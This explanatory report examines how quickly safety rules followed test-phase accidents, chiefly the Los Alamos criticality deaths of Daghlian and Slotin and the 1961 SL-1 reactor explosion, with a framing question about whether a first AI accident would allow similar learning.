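# Safety rules that followed test-phase accidents: how quickly they came, and whether AI would allow the same learning

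## What counts as a test-phase accident, and when has a rule followed?

Many safety rules for dangerous technologies were written after an accident. Some of those accidents happened in ordinary service and harmed passengers, patients or plant workers. Others happened earlier, while engineers or doctors were still learning how a new technology behaved, and four of these were followed by well-known changes. At Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, two physicists died in 1945 and 1946 after bringing plutonium too close to a chain reaction by hand. The laboratory later moved such work to remote control. Reactor engineers commonly trace the one-stuck-rod criterion to the 1961 explosion of SL-1, a small US Army reactor. The criterion requires a reactor to stay shut down even with its most effective control rod fully withdrawn. NASA redesigned the Apollo spacecraft after a fire killed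 three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. European regulators wrote guidance on first doses in humans after TGN1412, an experimental antibody, nearly killed six volunteers in London in 2006.

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) use this kind of history in opposite ways. Some expect safety rules to follow an accident, as they did before, while others doubt that anyone would be able to write them after a first serious AI accident.

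The argument rests on the claim that rules follow accidents, and that claim covers quite different histories. Sometimes people learn from the first accident of its kind. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in January 1968, staff were trying to work an air bubble out of a tube when, probably because the bubble moved, extra uranium solution ran into a test vessel and set off a chain reaction. Nobody received a significant dose, and a simple change to the apparatus kept bubbles out afterwards. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists it among 38 accidents with reactors and nuclear experiments. In other cases, the first accident changes little and the rule comes only after another. Los Alamos looks like an example, because its two fatal accidents came nine months apart and involved the same plutonium core.

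Sometimes the rule existed before the accident. At Mol in Belgium in 1965, the safety report for an experimental reactor forbade moving a hand-positioned control rod before the vessel had been emptied of water. The operator overlooked this and ordered a technician to swap two rods; doctors later had to amputate the technician's left foot. At Chalk River in Canada, around 1950, a technician used a chip of wood to hold down a pump button that he was supposed to press again every ten seconds or so. At the Soviet weapons institute Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968, a senior specialist who had theatre tickets for that evening disregarded the principle that any unmeasured assembly must be treated as critical. He and his junior colleague both died. The sensible response to accidents like these is to enforce the rule or add hardware that makes it harder to break, but counting that response as the discovery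 of a rule overstates what people learned.

### Where the test phase ends

A test-phase accident is one that happens while a technology is in experiments, prototypes, ground tests or first human trials, before routine use. People can disagree about what counts as an accident and what counts as the test phase.

The word "accident" is awkward when people meant to do damage. In July 1954 engineers in Idaho deliberately shot the central control rod out of BORAX-I, an experimental reactor they no longer needed, expecting to melt about 4% of its fuel plates. The reactor released 135 megajoules instead of the predicted 80, and a steam explosion threw a mechanism weighing about a tonne some thirty feet into the air. McLaughlin and colleagues call this an accident only in the sense that it was larger than expected. That seems the right test, and it counts only what went beyond the planned experiment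 as an accident, even though nobody received any radiation.

"Before routine use" is harder to apply, as SL-1 shows. The Army wanted small power plants that soldiers could assemble at Arctic radar stations, and SL-1 was the prototype. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024), it first sustained a chain reaction on 11 August 1958, and the first military crew had finished training on it by May 1959. When it exploded in January 1961, it had run on and off for more than two years, and the men inside were finishing routine maintenance. McLaughlin and colleagues accordingly class it as a working reactor, separate from the 33 accidents in facilities where people were studying the assemblies themselves. But the Army was still using SL-1 to find out whether the design, including the building, would work at stations it had not yet equipped. SL-1 is therefore a test-phase case,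 though a borderline one. Its use for training weighs against that classification more than its running time does, since a reactor can run for years while still a prototype.

The TGN1412 trial counts as a test-phase accident even though the British medicines regulator had approved it, as Chemistry World reported in *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*. The approval only gave permission to run an experiment. Routine use of a drug starts when doctors may prescribe it to patients, and TGN1412 was years from that point. Because the regulator had approved the trial, it had its own judgement to examine afterwards as well as the company's.

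The definition excludes accidents in ordinary production, where workers were making a product rather than running a test. McLaughlin and colleagues count 22 accidental chain reactions in plants that process nuclear material, which killed nine people. The reactor and experiment accidents involved the same physics and killed twelve.

### What kind of rule, and who must obey it

A safety rule is a ban, design criterion, required procedure, official guidance or law that places a lasting constraint on later work. One-off responses do not qualify. Immediately after the SL-1 explosion, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw American nuclear work, surveyed the country's 47 licensed reactors, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The survey does not count as a rule because it did not by itself constrain later work.

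A local ban is the fastest rule to make. A laboratory director can forbid an operation in an afternoon, but the ban binds only that laboratory's staff. A required procedure works the same way, and both depend on people following them even when they are tired or in a hurry.

A design criterion binds designers, and it affects operators through the equipment they receive. For example, plants that handle uranium solutions can use vessels so narrow that the liquid inside cannot sustain a chain reaction, whatever its concentration. An operator can then make a bad mistake in mixing and still be safe, although McLaughlin and colleagues warn that several such vessels close together can sustain a chain reaction. The criterion may appear in a customer's contract, in official guidance or in law, and how firmly it binds the designer depends on who wrote it.

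Guidance is the form most likely to mislead an outsider. The European Medicines Agency's *Procedure for European Union Guidelines and Related Documents* (2009) describes guidelines on medicines as "soft law" with a "quasi-binding" character. They have no legal force, and a company may take another route if it justifies doing so. American nuclear guidance also contains no requirements of its own, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance Development*, a reactor operator may commit to following a guide as a condition of its licence, which makes the guide binding on that operator. In practice, guidance probably has more influence than its legal status suggests, because a company that departs from it must persuade the officials who will decide on its application.

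Law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. It is usually the slowest of these forms of rule to make and the hardest to undo. In European medicines regulation, it consists of directives, regulations and decisions, together with national rules.

### Where to stop the clock

The lag is the time from an accident to a specified later step. This report distinguishes four steps: the order that halts work, the first statement of the rule, its formal adoption, and the introduction of new equipment or practices into use.

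Suppose a company is testing a new high-pressure gas tank when the tank bursts and injures a technician. The manager stops all tests that afternoon. Three months later an investigator recommends that nobody enter a test cell while a tank is under pressure. A standards body adopts the recommendation after two years, and the last test site installs remote controls three and a half years after that.

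| Where the clock stops | Date | Lag from the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Work halted | 1 March 2001 | same day |
| Rule stated | 1 June 2001 | 3 months |
| Rule formally adopted | 1 March 2003 | 2 years |
| New equipment in use at every site | 1 September 2006 | 5½ years |

The industry's response took hours or more than five years, depending on which step is counted. Lags can be compared between technologies only if they are measured to the same step in each. The halt is the least informative step to use, because it allows time to learn from the accident but doesn't show that anyone has. The British regulator, for example, suspended the TGN1412 trial before it knew the cause of the reactions, as The Scientist reported in *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*.

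The gap between stating a rule and adopting it is partly deliberate. For a European guideline, officials release a concept paper for comment, draft the guideline, release the draft for comment, deal with the replies and then adopt a final text. Each round of comment delays adoption but gives critics a chance to catch a bad rule.

Changing hardware can take even longer. Before the first Soviet accident in a processing plant, in March 1953, nearly all the plants' vessels had shapes that favoured output over safety. The plants had replaced more than 95% of them by 1968, some fifteen years after the accident. American specialists, many of them veterans of nuclear experiments, published a first *Nuclear Safety Guide* in 1957, a year before the first such accident in an American plant. National standards came in the mid-1960s. Whether the American rule preceded or followed an accident therefore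 depends on whether earlier laboratory accidents count.

That problem is when to start counting, because an accident may have had a precursor, an earlier event of the same kind that did less harm and could have prompted the rule. If another tank had burst in an empty cell in March 1999, the invented industry would have taken four years instead of two to adopt its rule after the first warning.

Deciding whether two accidents are "of the same kind" takes judgement. In December 1949 an operator at Los Alamos was testing two new control rods in a small research reactor, lifting them by hand. Either rod alone would have kept the reactor shut down. He lifted both and set off a burst of power, which he did not notice at once because nearly all the instruments were off. He received a small dose, and the reactor was undamaged. This was a precursor of SL-1 if the kind is "someone lifts control rods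 by hand", but not if it is "a boiling-water power plant explodes". Almost any disaster has a precursor if the description is broad enough, and the resemblance is always easier to see afterwards. A useful precursor has to be close enough that people could have drawn the later rule from it with what they knew at the time.

### What it means to survive an accident

Calling an accident survivable can mean at least three things. The people present may live, as all six TGN1412 volunteers did, though all three men at SL-1 died. The programme may continue, as Apollo did. Or society at large may escape harm, as it did in all four cases.

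For the purpose of learning, an accident is survivable if it leaves people and institutions able to find the cause and change what they do next. It helps if the people present survive, but this is not necessary. In 1997 an experimenter at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, saw a flash as he set a piece of copper on a uranium assembly. He walked out, shut the door and gave his chief the dimensions from his logbook. He died within three days. Investigators found that he had copied one figure from a 1972 record as 265 millimetres when it should have been 205. His account surely saved them time, but they would have had the logbook without it. No one present at the SL-1 explosion survived to be questioned, yet investigators published an explanation in July 1962, eighteen months later, working largely from the wreckage.

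The survival of the programme matters more, because a rule needs later work to apply to, though other programmes can also learn the lesson if someone publishes it. Learning requires the wider society to survive, with its investigators, its records and its power to stop the next test. Even then, learning is not guaranteed. The first edition of McLaughlin and colleagues' review, in 1967, and its 1989 revision contained almost nothing on Soviet accidents. Specialists could combine the two countries' records only after American and Russian laboratories began exchanging information in the early 1990s.

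A list of rules that followed accidents also has a selection effect, because it can include only accidents that somebody was able to learn from. We can't use even a long list to estimate how often a new technology's first serious accident will be one that people can learn from.

### The physics behind the two nuclear cases

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, giving off heat and a few new neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more nuclei, and the process repeats as a chain reaction. Its course depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1, sustains itself at a steady level if it is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Physicists call the steady state criticality. With a factor of 1.01, there are 2.7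 times as many neutrons after a hundred generations and about 21,000 times as many after a thousand.

A power reactor is critical whenever it runs steadily, so criticality is not in itself an accident. People can control the reaction because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds to minutes after the fission that led to them. While the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, power can rise slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Once the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own, which physicists call prompt criticality, no one can respond in time. In the SL-1 accident, power grew about 2.7-fold every four milliseconds. Such a burst usually ends itself because the heat expands the metal or boils the water, so fewer neutrons cause further fissions. A criticality accident can therefore kill the people beside it without destroying the building.

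A control rod absorbs neutrons, so pulling it out raises a reactor's multiplication factor. The shutdown margin is how far below criticality a reactor is when shut down, and it depends on which rods the engineer assumes are inserted. Suppose a reactor has a factor of 0.97 with every rod inserted, which gives a margin of 3%. If pulling out the strongest rod adds 0.05, the factor rises to 1.02 and there is no margin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shutdown margin* now defines the term with the strongest rod fully withdrawn, which builds in the one-stuck-rod assumption. McLaughlin and colleagues give SL-1 an estimated margin of 3% in late 1960. That estimate must be for the reactor with its central rod inserted, since pulling out that rod alone was enough to cause the explosion.

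The Los Alamos case also requires an explanation of neutron reflectors. Many neutrons in a small piece of plutonium escape through its surface before they can split a nucleus. A reflector is a layer of material around the plutonium, such as beryllium, graphite or water, that scatters some of these neutrons back in. Each reflector brick placed beside the plutonium therefore brings it nearer to criticality, although the amount of plutonium stays the same.

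## Why did Los Alamos ban hand assembly only after a second death?

Between February 1945 and May 1946, four chain reactions at Los Alamos went further than the experimenters intended. The third killed Harry Daghlian and the fourth killed Louis Slotin. The laboratory forbade its staff to assemble near-critical material by hand only after Slotin's accident.

Bomb designers needed to know how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction inside a given reflector, and in 1945 they could not calculate this accurately. To find out, they built critical assemblies, stacking the material piece by piece up to criticality or close to it while instruments counted the neutrons.

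McLaughlin and colleagues give the figures below. For scale, 10¹⁶ fissions release roughly enough heat to bring a litre of water to the boil. Without treatment, a whole-body dose of 400 to 500 rem kills about half of the people who receive it.

| Date | Material | Cause | Fissions | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1945 | 5.4 kg of uranium hydride in plastic | A deliberate burst grew too large | 6 × 10¹⁵ | None |
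| 6 June 1945 | 35.4 kg of enriched uranium | Water leaked into a box | 3–4 × 10¹⁶ | 66, 66 and 7.4 rep (an older unit) |
| 21 August 1945 | 6.2 kg of plutonium | A reflector brick fell | 10¹⁶ | 510 and about 50 rem |
| 21 May 1946 | The same plutonium | A reflector shell slipped | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Eight people, from 37 to 2,100 rem |

### Four bursts, only two of them called accidents

The February burst came from Dragon, a machine built to make bursts. Experimenters dropped a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a stack of cubes of the same material, and the stack was prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second as the slug passed through. They first managed this on 18 January 1945 and then made the bursts steadily larger. The one on 11 February was tens of thousands of times the typical size. Its heat blistered the cubes and swelled the assembly by about an eighth of an inch.

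In June a group stacked small uranium cubes into a rough ball inside a plastic box, put the box in a tank and began filling the tank with water. The box leaked, and water between the cubes slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to cause fission. The uranium went critical before the water had covered the box. The assembly had no shutdown device, and the inlet and drain valves were fifteen feet apart. The reaction stopped after five or ten seconds. Three people received nonfatal radiation doses, and the uranium was back in use three days later.

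Nobody counted either event as an accident at the time, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a technical history from Los Alamos. That is reasonable for Dragon, whose operators had wanted a burst and hurt nobody. It is harder to accept for the water tank, because people were standing beside an assembly that unexpectedly went critical, and they had no quick way to stop it. That event was similar enough to the two later fatal accidents that someone could have drawn the rule against hand assembly from it.

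One senior physicist did see the danger. Shortly before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, Robert Wilson was present when colleagues switched a neutron counter back on beside a stack of cubes and it lit up immediately. He recalled that a few more cubes would have taken the stack past criticality. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) relates that he complained furiously to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave for the test site the next day and let the matter drop. Wilson later believed that he might have saved two lives by pursuing it. He was judging in hindsight and felt guilty, and Oppenheimer might have done nothing with the test so near. Still, Oppenheimer had heard a specific warning about this kind of work before anyone died from it.

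Daghlian was working late at night, with only a guard twelve feet away. He was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks, each weighing 4.4 kg, around a plutonium sphere. As he held the last brick over the stack, his counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past criticality. As he drew back his hand, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had already received a fatal dose.

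Sources differ on how long he lived. McLaughlin and colleagues give 28 days. The encyclopedia article *Harry Daghlian* gives 25, as does Today I Found Out's *The Heart of a Nuclear Bomb and “Tickling the Dragon’s Tail”*, which dates his death to 15 September 1945, 25 days after the accident. That date is probably right, although both accounts are secondary.

Slotin had led the critical assemblies group since late 1945. Nine months to the day after Daghlian's accident, he was demonstrating the technique to colleagues with the same plutonium sphere and a reflector of two beryllium shells. He held the upper shell with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of that shell touched the lower one, and the tip of a screwdriver held up the opposite edge until the shell slipped and closed the gap.

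*The Slotin Accident*, from the Los Alamos Historical Society, includes a slightly different account by an eyewitness, Patrick Cleary. He remembered that Slotin was prising the shells apart to remove some spacers when the screwdriver slipped, the lower shell tilted and the spacers fell out. In both accounts, safety depended on a screwdriver that Slotin held by hand.

Slotin flung the shells apart, perhaps within half a second. Nobody could have expected a faster reaction, but it was too slow to save him. He died nine days later in the bed where Daghlian had died.

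### The nine months between the deaths

There is little evidence that the rules changed after Daghlian's death. *Harry Daghlian* mentions a special committee to review similar experiments and a new requirement that at least two people take part. Today I Found Out says the accident had little effect on official policy. The two accounts are compatible, because a two-person rule addressed the fact that Daghlian had been alone but would not have changed how people did the work. Slotin would have met the requirement, since he had seven people with him, and all seven received radiation doses.

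In April 1946 the laboratory also moved the experiments from the Omega Laboratory to Pajarito Canyon, a remote site with a few rudimentary buildings. Hugh Paxton, who later led the critical assemblies group, describes the move in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (1981). Slotin's accident happened there the following month, as the title of the laboratory's dose report, *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948), indicates. The experiments were now farther from the rest of Los Alamos, but the experimenters still worked as close to the plutonium as before.

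According to Paxton, staff went on handling assemblies themselves when they needed results urgently. He adds that Slotin's accident made building a remote-control facility more urgent, which implies that people already wanted one. A ban in August 1945 would therefore have stopped such work until someone built the facility. That would have been a real setback, but the laboratory accepted the same setback in May 1946.

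Before Daghlian's death, Los Alamos had much of the machinery it would later require, but it had not made the machinery compulsory or moved people away from the experiments. In 1944 and 1945, a group under the physicist Otto Frisch measured critical masses of uranium hydride. In some of these experiments, a pneumatic lift raised one part of the assembly into the other, and the equipment shut the reaction down automatically if the neutron count passed a set level. But the experimenters stayed in the same room, and they built some assemblies by hand with no safety features.

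*Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* defends the experimenters against the charge of sloppy work. Thousands of troops were dying each day in 1945, which put the laboratory under immense time pressure, and nobody could yet accurately estimate criticality for such complicated arrangements.

The dates support only part of this defence. Dragon, the water tank and Wilson's near miss all came during the war. Daghlian's accident came a week after Japan announced its surrender, which was hardly enough time for the laboratory to change its habits. But Slotin's accident came more than eight months after the formal surrender. The laboratory still had a deadline of sorts, because the United States was preparing to test bombs at Bikini Atoll that July. The Linda Hall Library notes that the laboratory had intended to use this plutonium core in the tests. Slotin was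 also due to go. But his fatal accident happened during a demonstration that could have waited.

Philip Morrison, a physicist and friend who was with Slotin during his illness, wrote two weeks after the accident of "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". The word "usual" weakens the defence because it suggests that haste had become a habit and continued after the reason for it had gone. Uncertainty is not much of a defence either, because if nobody could predict when an assembly would go critical, the experimenters had good reason to stand further away.

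Secrecy explains even less of the delay, because people inside the laboratory knew what had happened to Daghlian. Morrison's letters, which the Los Alamos Historical Society reproduces, describe how much the parallel with Daghlian's illness worried Slotin while he was in hospital. Outsiders could not have pressed for a change, since the official cause of Daghlian's death was "chemical burns", according to Today I Found Out.

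A likelier explanation is that the first death was easy to blame on circumstances. Daghlian had been alone, at night, holding a heavy brick, and each of those details suggested a small remedy. In Slotin's accident, other people were in the room, the reflector was different, and he was the head of the group. In both accidents, though, a person was holding back the last piece of reflector by hand. This explanation is an inference, since these histories include no surviving statement of the laboratory's reasoning. It would explain why a second accident could persuade people whom the first had not, but it does not excuse them, because the water tank accident had already shown what could happen to people who stood beside an assembly.

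### What replaced the hand

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory banned direct handling of nuclear material wherever it could lead to a critical arrangement, planned or accidental. The laboratory still needed the experiments, and Raemer Schreiber, who took over the group in September 1946, described the resulting design choices in an appendix to Paxton's history.

Designers chose to protect people with a quarter of a mile of empty canyon rather than with thick walls like those of a "hot cell", where an operator works mechanical hands from behind heavy shielding. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Someone 400 metres away receives about 1/160,000 of the dose at one metre, even before the air absorbs any of it. By that rule, a burst that gave 2,100 rem at one metre would give about a hundredth of a rem in the control room.

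They also had to choose between complex robots with something like human dexterity and ordinary machines that could make only a few simple movements, and they chose the ordinary machines. Either kind had to be able to reverse each step and to fail safely, and they judged gravity the most reliable way to do that. If a lift has to hold part of the assembly up, cutting the power lets that part fall away and stops the reaction.

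In April 1953, the Soviet laboratory at Sarov had its own accident, on a hydraulic table with no fast, gravity-driven release. An operator fitted 5 mm stops instead of 10 mm ones between the halves of a plutonium assembly, then closed it from a nearby control room. About 70 grams of plutonium melted before he lowered the table. The laboratory dismantled the machine and gave its successors fast shutdown systems.

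The first remote building at Pajarito opened in April 1947, eleven months after Slotin's accident. Staff called it the Kiva and ran it from an existing shack. They began with measurements that stayed below criticality. Their first critical assembly there, a uranium machine called Topsy, followed about eighteen months later.

The protocol for this work had five main requirements:

- People had to work remotely unless an assembly could go critical only through several independent and improbable failures at once.
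- They had to monitor the neutrons and bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to react.
- They had to predict the critical point from measurements made below it.
- Each assembly needed two independent devices, either of which could stop the reaction.
- The crew had to follow written procedures.

The third requirement depends on how an assembly multiplies neutrons. If experimenters put a neutron source inside an assembly, it multiplies the source's neutrons by M = 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. M is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. Its reciprocal, 1/M, is easier to use because it falls to zero at criticality. Suppose 1/M is 0.6 with ten blocks in place and 0.4 with fifteen. A straight line through those points reaches zero at twenty-five blocks, so the crew can expect criticality at about that number. Enrico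 Fermi had used the same method in Chicago in 1942 to predict when the first reactor would go critical.

Real 1/M curves bend, so the rules also limited the size of each step, and no single addition could cut 1/M by more than half. People could still stack material by hand, but only up to a multiplication of 10, which for a simple metal sphere means about three-quarters of a critical mass. The ban therefore limited hand assembly without ending it, and the crew had to demonstrate the safety margin by measurement. *Hazards Evaluation for the Los Alamos Critical Assembly Facility* (Geer, Koontz and colleagues, 1962) contains the full operating regulations.

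The regulations also defined "slowly" numerically. Nuclear engineers divide the gap between ordinary and prompt criticality into a hundred "cents" of reactivity. On machines meant to reach criticality, the major parts could add no more than five cents a second once neutron multiplication had passed 100, so crossing that gap would take at least twenty seconds. One of the two shutdown devices had to remove a hundred cents within a second.

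Other precautions kept people away from a running machine. The gate around the building opened with the same key as the machine's power switch in the control room, and the key could not be removed from the switch while the machine was running. Any crew member who doubted that a step was safe could stop the work.

According to Geer, Koontz and colleagues' *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* (1969), the 1947 regulations allowed no exceptions and were a natural reaction to the two deaths. By the late 1960s, a crew could depart from the general procedures if it explained why in a written plan and senior staff approved. The group had also concluded that a separate "Safety Man", with no other stake in the experiment, added little. The American Nuclear Society did not issue a national code for critical experiments until 1967. The code had much in common with the Los Alamos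 protocol, including remote operation and written plans.

### Whether the rule worked

Experimenters went on making mistakes at the new facility, and these tested the rule severely. Between 1951 and 1967 they had eight unplanned prompt bursts, each producing more fissions than the burst that killed Daghlian. People received radiation doses only when they went back into the buildings afterwards, and these doses stayed within the permitted limits.

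In February 1951 a safety device caused a burst of about 10¹⁷ fissions. A crew had finished an experiment with two pieces of uranium under water, and the fast-acting device began to lift one of them out. The movement through the water swung the pieces closer together. In April 1952 two people independently made the same arithmetic error and concluded that they could safely close a stack of eleven uranium plates. They had not plotted the 1/M curve that the regulations required. McLaughlin and colleagues note that the curve would have shown plainly that the stack was too large.

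The most damaging bursts came from Lady Godiva, a bare ball of enriched uranium weighing about 54 kg. From 1953 the group used it to make about a thousand controlled bursts of radiation for other experiments. Two bursts were larger than intended. In February 1954 somebody apparently adjusted a control rod wrongly before the chain reaction had started, and the burst warped one piece of uranium and bent some supports. In February 1957 the crew had just moved a large block of graphite and plastic close to the machine. Either they underestimated how many neutrons the block would reflect, or it slumped nearer. The middle of the uranium came close to melting, and the group retired the machine. A reflector too close to the core had also caused the burst that killed Daghlian, and the 1957 burst was twelve times as large.

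Geer and colleagues estimated that the eight bursts, which occurred over 21 years and more than 60,000 start-ups, cost about $4,600 in total. They were assessing their own facility and had good reason to present it well. But the bursts themselves are hard to dispute, and later accident reviews could not easily have omitted a death or serious injury.

Distance was the part of the protocol that protected people most. It kept them safe every time, although prediction failed in 1952, a shutdown device made matters worse in 1951, and people took short cuts despite written procedures. Geer and colleagues report a suspicion that urgency left over from the early weapons programme had contributed to the bursts of 1951 to 1957. In 1959 the group set up a safety committee, partly to discourage slapdash work. If the suspicion was right, the haste that people blame for the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin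 continued at Los Alamos for another decade, but no one was hurt.

Accidents at Soviet and Russian laboratories offer a rough comparison. The two specialists who died at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 were standing beside their assembly because the machine could not lower the upper half of its reflector by remote control, and one of them was guiding it by hand. The experimenter who died at Sarov in 1997 was also working by hand. At Sarov in 1963, two men received about 370 and 550 rem while adjusting a machine that still held its plutonium core. All five had broken local rules, so a written ban might not have protected them. This suggests that the quarter-mile separation and locked gate at Los Alamos mattered more than the wording of its rules.

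The rule covered only experiments, so it did not protect a worker who died at Los Alamos on 30 December 1958 in a plant that recovered plutonium from waste. Plutonium-rich solids had entered a tank one metre across, and a layer of solvent floating on top held about 3.1 kg of plutonium. That layer was 203 mm thick and would have gone critical at 210 mm. When the stirrer started, it pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the layer at the centre enough to make it critical. The worker, who was looking in through a sight glass, received roughly 12,000 rem and died 36 hours later.

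The laboratory's criticality committee had reviewed the whole plutonium process area about a month before the death. The laboratory already planned to replace the large tanks with pipes six inches wide, too narrow for a chain reaction in such solutions. Managers expected this to take six to eight months and judged that written controls, which had worked for more than seven years, would be enough until then. After the death, they installed the new equipment in about six weeks.

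## Where did the rule about one stuck control rod come from?

After 1946, Los Alamos protected its experimenters by keeping them a quarter of a mile from anything that might go critical. Power reactor staff can't stay that far away when they open the reactor for maintenance, so their safety depends on it staying shut down. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three military operators were working on top of SL-1, the Army's prototype power plant in Idaho, whose reactor could go critical if someone lifted a single control rod.

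At least one American reactor had satisfied the one-stuck-rod criterion since the 1940s, although engineers often credit the criterion to the deaths of these three men. Argonne National Laboratory, which designed SL-1, had also had an accident in 1952, when a group leader pulled a control rod out by hand.

### The evening of 3 January

SL-1 had 40 fuel assemblies in a vessel four and a half feet wide, with channels for nine control rods. Argonne used only five rods, one in the centre and four around it, and kept the other channels for a larger core the Army might want later. The central rod therefore provided much of the control over the chain reaction. In a small core, a rod in the middle absorbs far more neutrons than one near the edge, where many neutrons escape anyway.

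Each rod hung from a toothed rack that passed up through the reactor's lid to a motor. To connect or disconnect the motor drive, an operator had to raise the rod by hand, clamp the rack while he dealt with a nut and washer, and lower the rod again. The training manual limited the lift to four inches.

The crew had shut the reactor down on 23 December for maintenance. Early on 3 January a night shift took off the control rod drives, and during the day other staff slid 44 cobalt assemblies between the fuel plates to map the neutrons in the core. At 4 p.m. a supervisor, an operator-mechanic and a trainee came on duty to put the drives back. According to Idaho National Laboratory, two of them were directly over or very close to the reactor, working with the central rod, when the reactor went critical at 9:01 p.m.

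The power reached about 20,000 megawatts, nearly 7,000 times the heat output Argonne had designed the plant for. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) puts the total heat at only 130 megajoules, which SL-1 would have produced in about 43 seconds at normal power. But the heat came almost at once, and it drove the water above the core up against the lid. Pressures reached as much as 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the whole vessel jumped about nine feet.

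Rescuers found two of the men on the reactor floor, where the radiation was about 1,000 roentgens an hour, enough to give a potentially fatal dose in less than half an hour. One was still alive, but he died of a head injury within two hours of the explosion. The explosion had killed the other two men instantly. The Trinity Atomic Web Site's *Radiation Exposures Over 15 REM (Whole-Body)*, a transcript of an official accident list from 1971, records that 22 of the people who worked on the recovery received between 3 and 27 rem, and that the property loss was $4.35 million.

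### How investigators arrived at twenty inches

Officials suspected the central rod early. *AEC's Pittman Reports on the SL-1 Accident*, a 1961 article in the magazine *Nucleonics*, tentatively attributed the burst to the rod's movement, but allowed that the loss of a neutron absorber from the core might have caused it instead.

The Atomic Energy Commission appointed an investigation board the day after the accident. The board had to report before anyone could open the reactor, so it worked backwards from the size of the burst. Its findings, dated 10 May, appear in the commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961). A burst that large required the core to go 1 or 2% past criticality, at a rate of 2 to 4% a second. The board could think of only two possible causes, a sudden structural failure or an unusual movement of the central rod. The rod would have had to rise more than about 20 inches, almost as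 fast as a person could lift it.

The board found it extremely improbable that anyone had done this by accident, unless the rod had stuck in its channel and come free while one or more men were pulling hard on it. It had no direct evidence that the rod had stuck, and called this explanation only "less implausible" than the others. It found no evidence to support sabotage or a hydrogen explosion.

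General Electric then took the reactor apart for the Commission. Its staff moved the vessel to a shielded workshop, cut it open and found the central rod jammed in its channel at a height equivalent to a 20-inch lift. This finding is convincing mainly because the board had used the burst to estimate how far the rod was lifted before anyone had seen it. General Electric concluded that a person could have raised the rod that far fast enough to cause the burst, and that no other way of withdrawing it fitted the evidence. According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators also built a mock-up with weighted rods and had men try to lift them, some weaker than the crew, some similar in strength and some stronger.

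Nobody has established why the man lifted the central rod. Idaho National Laboratory gives the popular explanation, that the rod had a history of sticking and a crew member pulled too hard while reconnecting it. The evidence for that history is thin. Witnesses told the board that the central rod had never given trouble, though the logs include at least one failure to fall freely shortly before the accident. On 23 December, when other rods stuck, the central one dropped cleanly in 0.81 seconds. It might still have jammed during the eleven days of shutdown and maintenance that followed, but the three people who could have confirmed this died in the accident.

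The man may have been freeing a jammed rod, or he may have misjudged the lift or acted deliberately. A designer did not need to know which, because in each case one person could start the reactor by hand.

### The arithmetic of a single rod

A control rod's worth is its effect on the chain reaction. Engineers express it as a percentage, as they do the shutdown margin. A core goes critical if someone removes a rod whose worth is greater than the core's shutdown margin.

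Combustion Engineering, the company that ran SL-1 for the Commission, calibrated some of the rods in August and September 1960. The following description of the cold reactor is based on its figures and the estimated margin of 3% late that year.

| Rod fully withdrawn | Worth of the rod | State of the core |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% below criticality |
| One side rod | about 1.5% | about 1.5% below |
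| Central rod | about 5.3% | about 2.3% above |

SL-1 failed the criterion only because of its central rod. It would have stayed shut down with any one of its side rods out. The 5.3% is rough because the company had measured the central rod over just the first twelve inches of its travel and estimated the rest from the shape of another rod's curve.

From the same calibrations, engineers estimated that the core would go critical with the central rod 17.3 inches out and prompt critical at 19.5 inches. The crew could therefore have raised the rod about thirteen inches past the four-inch limit without harm, but about two inches more would have taken the core from critical to prompt critical. Those two inches add about 0.7% in reactivity, which would have taken between a fifth and a third of a second at the board's rate of 2 to 4% a second.

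To satisfy the criterion, a designer has to make the margin with all rods inserted larger than the worth of the strongest rod. One way is to spread the total worth more evenly among the rods. SL-1's five rods were worth about 11.3% together. If each had been worth the same, about 2.3%, the core would have stayed 0.7% below criticality with any one of them out. Nine equal rods with the same total would have left it 1.7% below. Real rods are never equal, because a rod near the center is worth more, so designers tend to use many rods, load less surplus fuel, or add some other absorber that nobody can lift out by hand.

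Using the spare channels might not have saved SL-1. Calculations for the reactor showed that four full T-shaped rods in those channels would be worth about 3.3%. But by late 1960, two of the channels already held makeshift absorbers worth roughly 1%, which the new rods would have replaced. The margin would have risen to a little over 5%, about equal to the worth of the central rod, and a careful designer would not have relied on it because the figures were so uncertain.

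The calculation has to assume the worst conditions as well as the worst rod. Cold water slows neutrons better than hot water and steam. A running reactor also accumulates xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and decays within days of a shutdown. One set of calculations for a fresh SL-1 core with all its rods out gave a multiplication factor of 1.026 at power, with its usual xenon, and 1.078 when cold. A core that is safe with one rod out on the day it shuts down can therefore become unsafe a few days later, during maintenance.

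An engineer also can't add up figures measured one rod at a time, because each rod's effect depends on where the others are. Combustion Engineering got 1.5% for one side rod when it moved the others together to compensate, and about 2.5% for the same rod when a neighbouring rod was fully inserted. A convincing test requires measuring the core with the strongest rod out, or calculating that arrangement directly.

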